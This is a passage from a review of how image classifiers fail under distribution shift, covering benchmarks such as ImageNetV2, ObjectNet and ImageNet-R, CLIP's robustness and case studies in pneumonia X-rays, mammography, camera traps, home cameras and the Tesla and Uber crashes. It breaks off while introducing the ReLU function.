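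Networks that had no part in the filtering also misclassified most of the pictures. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, classified about 2% correctly, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, 28.2%. The study by Hendrycks and colleagues thus shows that different designs share many weaknesses, but it does not estimate how common the difficult pictures are.

Label errors are the main complaint about ObjectNet. Borji pointed out possible problems with its labels but, according to Taori's group, still found a substantial drop in accuracy after accounting for them. ObjectNet photographs can also show several objects, and a model gets no credit for naming one other than the labeled object.

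ObjectNet's drop in accuracy is better established than its cause. Barbu's group reports that accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. But they ranked the conditions separately within each class before averaging, which produces a gap by chance even if the conditions make no difference. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy on a class were 30% in every room, its measured accuracy in the best and worst of the four rooms would still typically differ by about 15 points. The gap would be smaller for classes with very low accuracy, so chance could easily explain most of the reported figure, but perhaps not all of it. The renders and composites described earlier are better evidence that pose and background matter, because they vary one thing while holding the others fixed.

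### A nearly straight line

The surveys also turned up a regularity. If each model is a point on a graph, with its ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the new photographs on the vertical axis, the points fall close to a line. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted this one:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

With an ordinary accuracy of 78.3%, ResNet-152 should score 66.7% on ImageNetV2. It scored 67.0%.

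Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models. Among the standard models, ordinary accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and about 95% of it on ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several collections, including satellite images and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When accuracy on new photographs was plotted against ordinary accuracy for CIFAR-10, even methods much older than deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. One of these methods, nearest neighbours, gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. Stopping the training early, changing a network's size or using only 1% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

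The general theory of distribution shift limits how far the two accuracies can differ, but the limits are wide enough to allow almost any pattern, so the theory gives no reason to expect this one.

Recht's group offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Each photograph has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct label rises with the skill minus the difficulty. Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

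z = (s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1)

Here z is the accuracy on the probit scale, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but z is still a linear function of s, so z on one test set is a linear function of z on the other.

In an invented example, the difficulty of the images has a variance of 1 in each of two test sets, with a mean of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A classifier with a skill of 1 gets 76% of the first set right and 64% of the second. A classifier with a skill of 2 gets 92% and 86%. The better classifier loses less accuracy on the harder set, as the better ImageNet models did, even though it has no special advantage on that set.

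The researchers stress that this is an illustration and may not be the true explanation. On this interpretation, all the models on the line behave as if they differed only in a single general skill, and as if one test set were harder than the other by the same amount for every model.

### Effective robustness

A model can do better on new photographs just because it is a better classifier. Taori's group therefore measures how far a model lies above the line:

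effective robustness = measured accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy that the line predicts

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on new photographs minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score, using a line fitted to models trained in the standard way on ImageNet. The best CLIP model in OpenAI's 2021 paper scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%, so CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is about 5.7 points, compared with 0.3 for ResNet-152.

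By this measure, the robustness methods of 2020 helped very little on new photographs. The survey included 86 models with some protection, such as adversarial training or distorted training images, and most of them stayed close to the line on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Resistance to blur and noise was only weakly related to effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24), and resistance to adversarial pixel changes was unrelated to it (−0.05).

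Models trained on much larger datasets were the main exceptions, and their gains were small. The three best had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points on ImageNetV2. One of the three was Noisy Student, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images fell slightly below the line, at −0.23 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion with their ImageNet-R results. Training on two kinds of heavily altered pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions from 36.1% to 46.8% and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. But networks trained on photographs of North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the alterations tested helped much. Altered training pictures seem to help when the new images differ in texture and style, but do little when the objects themselves look different, so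 a claim of "robustness" is not very informative unless it names the test set.

Effective robustness has to be read alongside plain accuracy, because a model can score high on it and still be less accurate on shifted images than an ordinary model. Taori's group also tested models on neighbouring frames of a video, scoring each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on those worst frames was 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network without the training, because the training had lowered their accuracy on everything.

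### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found several exceptions to the close relation between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data. The relation was much looser when CIFAR-10 pictures had random noise added than when they had fog added. On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from training, models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test data scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that weren't.

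*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with features unrelated to the class, can be enough to make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. To fit the wrong labels, a model has to tell those images apart from the correctly labelled ones, and it can use the irrelevant features to do so. These features do little harm while they keep their usual values, but they can cause many errors once those values change. The group proved a lower bound on the error for linear classifiers, which establishes that the reversal is possible but not how often it occurs with ordinary photograph collections, where the linear relation has mostly held.

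*CNS-Bench* (2025) increases the strength of changes such as snow or a cartoon style step by step. The differences between models varied with both the kind of change and its strength. Larger models were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. Effective robustness was meant to remove this effect of baseline accuracy.

### CLIP, well above the line

OpenAI's 2021 results for CLIP looked very different from those in the earlier surveys. The table below compares CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. The last column gives Google's 2022 scores for CoCa, a larger model that was trained on billions of images and, like CLIP, chose among written class names to label each image.

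| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP (2021) | CoCa (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.7% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 77.6% |

The accuracy drops that made these test sets famous have largely disappeared for the best models trained on web-scale data, and scores on ImageNet-R leave little room to improve. Researchers still use the older sets. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (November 2026), for example, includes ImageNetV2 among its tests of distribution shift.

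Some of CLIP's advantage comes from the way the comparison works. The line describes models trained on ImageNet, whose training data closely resemble ImageNet's own test photographs. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so even the ordinary test differs somewhat from its training, and one would expect it to lose less accuracy when moving to another collection. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites results from Andreassen and colleagues that fit this explanation. When a model like CLIP is trained further on a particular dataset, its effective robustness declines almost steadily. But CLIP is 40 points more accurate than the ResNet on ObjectNet, and the difference in training labels can hardly explain a gap that large.

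CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. It was trained on 400 million images from different sources, with captions instead of labels and a different loss, and it used written class names at test time. Any of these differences might have been responsible.

Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of captions from that of the training images. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, which gave them a set of images with both captions and labels. They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions by CLIP's method and another on the labels in the usual way. If captions made a model robust, the first model should have risen above the line, but both stayed roughly on it.

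The researchers also ran the comparison in the other direction, with 15 million captioned photographs from a more varied Flickr collection. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used any matches as ordinary labels, with no language model involved. This network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's own method on the same pictures. They concluded that the variety of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help only indirectly, by making it possible to use varied pictures that nobody has labelled. The number of images alone does not explain that robustness, since training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

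This experiment is well designed but has one weakness. Captions might matter more for stronger models, and the best network trained on ImageNet captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below CLIP's 76.2%. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences produced its robustness. Still, the evidence that the training images produced it is much stronger than the evidence for any other explanation.

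### Removing familiar pictures, then whole styles

CLIP may do well on sketches because its training images include many of them. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that test sets defined by a visual style overlap with the LAION-400M collection. Their own benchmark, LAION-C, is based on a similar concern that models have already seen the test distortions in training.

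In 2023 Mayilvahanan's group tested whether CLIP did well mainly because its training data contained near-copies of the test pictures. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test picture than the closest ImageNet training photograph was, then retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, and much higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. Near-copies were therefore not the main reason for CLIP's success.

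That experiment excluded only images too close to a particular test picture, so many sketches and paintings stayed in the training data. In work first released in 2024 and published in 2025, the group sorted LAION images into natural photographs and renditions such as sketches and paintings, and trained CLIP models only on the photographs. These models did much worse on renditions than models trained on a mixture of the two. The researchers concluded that training examples in the same style as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and described its generalisation to new styles as partly an illusion.

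The two results are compatible. A model that has seen thousands of other sketches can recognise a new sketch of a banjo without having seen anything closely resembling it. That ability is useful, but ImageNet-Sketch measured a different one when it was introduced, which was recognising a sketch without ever having seen one before. For a model trained on the open web, the benchmark is now closer to an ordinary test set.

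None of this explains CLIP's results on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. The training images may have helped by including a greater variety of poses, rooms and cameras, but this is harder to check because hundreds of millions of photographs are more difficult to sort by pose than by style.

### Animals on common and rare backgrounds

Another limitation of the standard test sets is that researchers designed them around the failures of ImageNet models, so they may miss failures typical of CLIP. To find such failures, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of real wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind has two groups of photographs with the same label, one showing the animal on a common background and the other on a rarer one. None of the images are composites.

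One CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% on grass. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy on the rarer backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet lost less, although they had lost more than CLIP models on the older test sets. Larger CLIP models and those trained on more carefully filtered data did better, while more data of the same quality helped little.

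The comparison between the two families has the same flaw as ImageNet-A. The researchers kept the animals and backgrounds on which a particular CLIP model lost accuracy, so the test was bound to make CLIP look worse than models that weren't used in the selection. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ImageNet models generally depend less on backgrounds. The drop for other CLIP models, including ones trained on OpenAI's data, is more informative. It agrees with the results on the pasted scenes described earlier, where CLIP's accuracy also declined as the background became less suitable.

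Photographs of polar bears on grass may differ from photographs on snow in more than background. A white bear stands out more against grass, if anything, but it may be thinner, dirtier or farther from the camera. Composite images avoid this problem but introduce edges where the animal was pasted in. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

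### What comparisons between models can show about causes

A survey of existing models does not control how they differ. Noisy Student differs from ResNet-50 in size, design, training images and training method, so a survey cannot show which of these put it above the line. A survey also cannot show that higher ordinary accuracy causes higher accuracy on new photographs, because both could have risen when researchers improved something else.

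The linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets is better supported than most correlations, because researchers have also tested it by changing individual models. When Miller and colleagues varied only the amount of training data or only the length of training, the two accuracies changed together along the same line. This is good evidence that ordinary improvements carry over to those test sets, but the results on tissue slides show that they may not carry over to future ones.

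Changing a single feature of the training data can reveal causes that a survey would miss. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that file compression and cameras leave in the pixels. In LAION, for instance, football pictures tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land, so a trace of the lens is a weak clue to the subject. The group recompressed ImageNet photographs so that each class tended to have its own compression setting, then trained a ResNet-50 on them. As they strengthened the link between class and setting, the network became more accurate on test photographs with matching settings and less accurate on the original ones. They also used CLIP's method to train networks on three samples of LAION with weaker, normal and stronger links between camera settings and subjects. The camera's traces interfered more with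 recognising the subject when the link was stronger.

A person looking at the pictures would see no difference between these training sets, and new photographs can differ from old ones in the same way. ObjectNet's photographs were taken on workers' phones in 2018 or 2019, while ImageNet's came from the cameras Flickr users had a decade earlier. Some of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet could therefore come from the change in cameras rather than from rotations, rooms or viewpoints. A graph of 204 models would look the same whether or not it did.

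## Failures in hospitals, wildlife monitoring, homes and cars

Hospital X-rays carry traces of the equipment that made them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied how these traces affect networks that detect pneumonia. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

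They scored the networks by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with signs of pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training X-rays | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
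| both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did somewhat worse at the other. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

The largest fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, is misleading because the 0.931 is the odd result. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH's X-rays alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it had trained on.

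It came from a difference in how common pneumonia was. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a positive label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled the hospital's reports also counted cases in which the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore do well on the mixed test. If ties count as half, its score is:

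AUC = (share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai + share of other X-rays that come from NIH) ÷ 2

In the whole collection these shares are about 0.91 and 0.80, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. A separate network did so for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The token wasn't necessary, though, since most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 X-rays. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital stored one maker's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal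 only when they looked through the images by hand.

None of this proves that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue. To test that, the team made five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals, mixed | AUC on Indiana |
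|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, but its score in Indiana did not improve. Because Indiana had few cases, each score in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, so the differences within that column could be partly due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant for all four sets with unequal rates.

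Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A network that learned to detect tubes might do well at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues raised this risk but did not test it.

Scores can also rise at a new site. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, a network scored 5% to 11% higher on outside X-rays than on those from its own collection. The researchers attributed the gain to greater agreement among the doctors who labelled the outside images. A difference between two hospitals' scores may therefore reflect the labelling as much as the network.

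### Later medical models

Pathology models analyse microscope images of tissue, which vary with the stain and scanner used. De Jong's group tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). The models' features predicted the medical centre more accurately than they predicted the tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the accuracy for the centre was 93% to 99% in nine of the ten models. When a classifier built on these features misidentified a cancer, it tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same centre.

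Larger training sets seem to help but do not solve the problem. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues compared 20 models and found that those trained on more data were generally more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Accuracy still dropped between centres after the team both standardised the stain colours and corrected the models' features.

A model trained on images from many hospitals can still rely on traces of the hospital if each one supplies different diseases. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, has tissue from more than 140 institutions. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the collection stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognizes the site can therefore infer the type of cancer without using the appearance of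 the cells.

Recent evidence on chest X-rays is thinner. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained networks on NIH's X-rays and tested them on another collection, CheXpert, where the networks had respectable AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Without a matching test on new NIH images, we can't tell how much worse the networks did on CheXpert. The researchers could also predict which folder an X-ray came from using a vision-language model's features, but they note that nobody has verified that the folders correspond to hospitals.

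### Breast screening

A change of equipment can make a model's decisions less reliable even if the model still ranks patients well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 older mammograms, the system found 54.1% of cancers, including those diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The system's specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared) was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

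The team then ran the system at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. The system recommends recalling a woman for more tests if her score passes a threshold, which the team had set using mammograms from about 2016. After two weeks it was recommending far too many recalls, so the team raised the threshold.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
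|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| first human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| first human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The system's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so it still ranked them well, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. New machines are one likely reason. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. But the human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed, so the new machines can't fully explain the shift. The adjustment was only partly successful. The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and service 2 still missed that target by a wide margin.

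The best evidence that such systems can help in practice comes from a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. In one group, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and determined whether one or two of them read each mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

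| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant. The difference in the last row is not, but the result does show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the same trial, in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

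The Swedish trial is much stronger evidence about everyday use than a comparison of AUCs, because the researchers randomly chose which women had AI-supported screening and followed what happened to them. It does not contradict the British study, since it tested radiologists working with AI in one national programme, and a threshold that suits that programme may still be wrong for the machines in another.

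### Animals at new camera sites

The example of the cow on a beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). They gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in a pasture, its labels included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". It labelled a third cow, also by the sea, "mammal" but not "cow".

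These three pictures are an illustration, and a milder one than many retellings suggest. All five labels for the beach picture were reasonable. The service left out the cow but didn't mistake it for anything else, and "cow" may have been sixth on the list.

The main study, by Beery and colleagues, used 57,868 camera-trap pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. Biologists fix a camera trap in one place, and it takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes, so a network can easily learn what each site looks like. The researchers trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

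| Pictures given to the network | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| pictures cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| cropped, with a burst of pictures correct if any one is | 5.52% | 12.06% |

The sites were all in one region and had a similar mix of species, so unfamiliar animals can't explain the difference. Cropping away most of the background cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. That fits the laboratory evidence that backgrounds matter, but cropping also makes the animal larger, which helps at every site. Even with cropping, the error rate more than doubled at new sites, so something besides the wider background must differ, such as the lighting, the camera or the animals' distance from it.

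The researchers trained on even days and tested on odd ones to keep the season and vegetation the same. This isolates the effect of location, but it also made the familiar sites easier than they would be in practice. A biologist who used the network on next year's pictures would probably see an error rate above 19.06%, even at a site from the training set.

Moving a classifier to another region adds new species as well as new backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) warned in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy can collapse in such cases. They proposed using a general detector to find any animal in the picture and a classifier trained on a modest number of local pictures to name the species. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the 2018 pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to test a move between continents.

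O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) give a more extreme example in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*. A convolutional network trained on more than three million camera-trap pictures from 18 American studies was about 97% accurate on pictures like those it had trained on. On other collections from the same region, its accuracy fell to as low as about 36%. This worst result comes from an opinion piece that selects cases to support its argument, so it is weak evidence of the typical drop.

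O’Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that nearly all current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly controlled tasks. That goes too far for ordinary photographs, where models kept almost the same ranking when Recht's group repeated the ImageNet test. But they sensibly recommend that researchers publish the exact test images and the conditions in which a result should hold, and let users try a model on their own labelled pictures before adopting it. A biologist would learn more from testing a model on a few hundred labelled pictures from the site than from another benchmark score.

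### Home cameras that report fires and bears

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on mistakes by security cameras that use AI to describe their footage, in an article also published by Hindustan Times as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*. A Wyze camera in Houston alerted its owner at work that her neighbour's house was on fire, after mistaking the brake lights of the neighbour's car for flames. The same camera also mistook a reflection in her window for a tornado. A Ring camera on Long Island reported a large raccoon as a dark-coloured bear, and a camera in Florida reported its owner, who was wearing brown clothes, as a bear.

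A Wyze co-founder said that the descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with user feedback, but that the models still have billions of unique situations to learn. A Ring spokesman said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that the company uses customer input to refine its model.

The videos prove that these errors happened, but they don't show how often. Wyze has more than 13 million users, and there are over 100 million active Ring and Blink devices, but Ring's spokesman did not disclose how many customers use the AI descriptions. A reporter could write the same article even if the error rate were 100 times higher. Suppose that a million cameras each send ten descriptions a day. If one description in 100,000 were as wrong as the fire alert, owners would get 100 such alerts a day. At one in 1,000, they would get 10,000.

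It is also unclear whether these are out-of-distribution failures. Security cameras often record brake lights at night and raccoons in gardens, so the training data may include them, but the makers have not made it public. The pictures may instead have been dark, distorted or ambiguous. For example, the woman misidentified as a bear was behind a screen that may have warped the image.

### The Florida crash of 2016

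Official crash investigations are much more detailed than news reports because investigators can obtain the vehicle's data. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, which combined cruise control with automatic steering. The car passed under the trailer, and the driver died.

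The NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. The system gave no warning and didn't brake, the driver did nothing either, and the car was still travelling at 74 miles per hour just before the impact. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for so long.

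The Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* quotes an NTSB finding that the car's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and could not do so. If so, the crash is little evidence of how image classifiers handle white trucks. Many retellings say the trailer's white side was invisible against a bright sky. The car's data can't confirm or rule this out, because the only camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

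NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, when a car with Autopilot on struck a semitrailer, killing the car's driver. Two such deaths make a freak accident less likely, but calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many trucks these cars encountered without crashing.

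### The death in Tempe in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with an experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the labels the system gave her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
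|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown object | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
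| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The changing labels are recognition errors, but an ordinary image classifier did not make them. The vehicle combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In the NTSB's timeline, the first label came from radar and all the later ones came from lidar.

The wrong labels did so much harm partly because the system discarded the record of where an object had been whenever its label changed. It therefore kept treating a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. Even when a label lasted long enough for the system to estimate her movement, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

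A correct prediction would have left plenty of time. At 3.9 seconds before the impact the vehicle was about 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 miles per hour (20 metres per second). The braking needed to stop in that distance is:

deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 20² ÷ (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 metres per second squared

The system classed braking as emergency braking only above 7 metres per second squared, so this would have been a fairly ordinary stop. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

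The system's planning then made things worse. It determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent violent stops for false alarms. The system did not alert the operator during that second. By the end of the delay the crash was unavoidable, and in such cases the system was designed only to give a warning and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. Uber changed this too.

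The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight and for cutting the test crew from two people to one. It noted that the company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

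The software in the Tempe crash failed to recognise a pedestrian, and people often cite the crash as an example of that failure. The investigation shows that she could still have survived if the software had kept a record of her movement or braked sooner, or if its supervisor had been alert.

Supervision is generally a weak safeguard. NTSB's *Automated Vehicles* says that driver-assistance systems have considerable limitations and are designed on the assumption that the driver stays continuously engaged. Yet drivers have little reason to stay engaged when a system usually works, a problem the board calls automation complacency. Something similar may happen in hospitals. Sánchez cites small or non-randomised studies in which readers became much less accurate when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

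### The tank detector

The oldest example of such a failure is a story that may not be true. In the usual version, the American army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It worked perfectly on held-out test photographs but failed in the field. The photographs with tanks had cloudy skies and those without had sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Details such as the weather and whose tanks they were vary between tellings, and nobody has traced the story to a published experiment. Without the photographs or the network, nobody can check whether the weather was the cue.

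The tank-detector story survives partly because it is plausible, which also makes people less likely to ask for a source. A network could learn to recognize the weather instead of tanks, much as the pneumonia networks learned to recognize the hospital. Retelling changes even the cases that have a source. Accounts of the husky classifier often omit that it was deliberately trained badly, and accounts of the Florida crash now treat the white trailer as the established cause. The pneumonia study is a documented example of the failure in the tank story, with named hospitals, error figures and an experiment that varied the suspected cue.

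## Whether a model's confidence warns of its errors

Many of these failures would do less harm if a model's confidence fell whenever its label was likely to be wrong, because a doctor or another sensor could then take over. But confidence can stay high when the label is wrong. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, and networks labelled many of them as familiar objects with confidence above 0.99.

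Their search worked like selective breeding. A program changed an image at random, gave it to the network and kept the result if it set a new record for confidence in any class. One version changed pixels separately, and the other changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical or repeating patterns.

| Network | What the program changed | Median confidence reached |
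|---|---|---|
| LeNet, trained on MNIST digits | pixels or formula | 0.9999 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | pixels | 0.216 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | formula | 0.881 |

Nguyen and colleagues' program found static that AlexNet labels with near-certainty for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. It succeeded far more often with patterns, many of which contain a trace of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Their explanation is that a classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, without estimating P(X), the probability of the image itself. Red stitching distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes, so it raises the classifier's confidence in "baseball" even when the image contains no ball.

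Adding the patterns to the training data as an extra class didn't help on MNIST, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, it lowered the median confidence that a new search could reach to 0.117. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula, into the extra class. It had apparently learned to recognise images made this way, which is easier than learning to recognise meaningless ones.

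### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that extreme confidence is built into a large family of networks. Between their weighted sums, these networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

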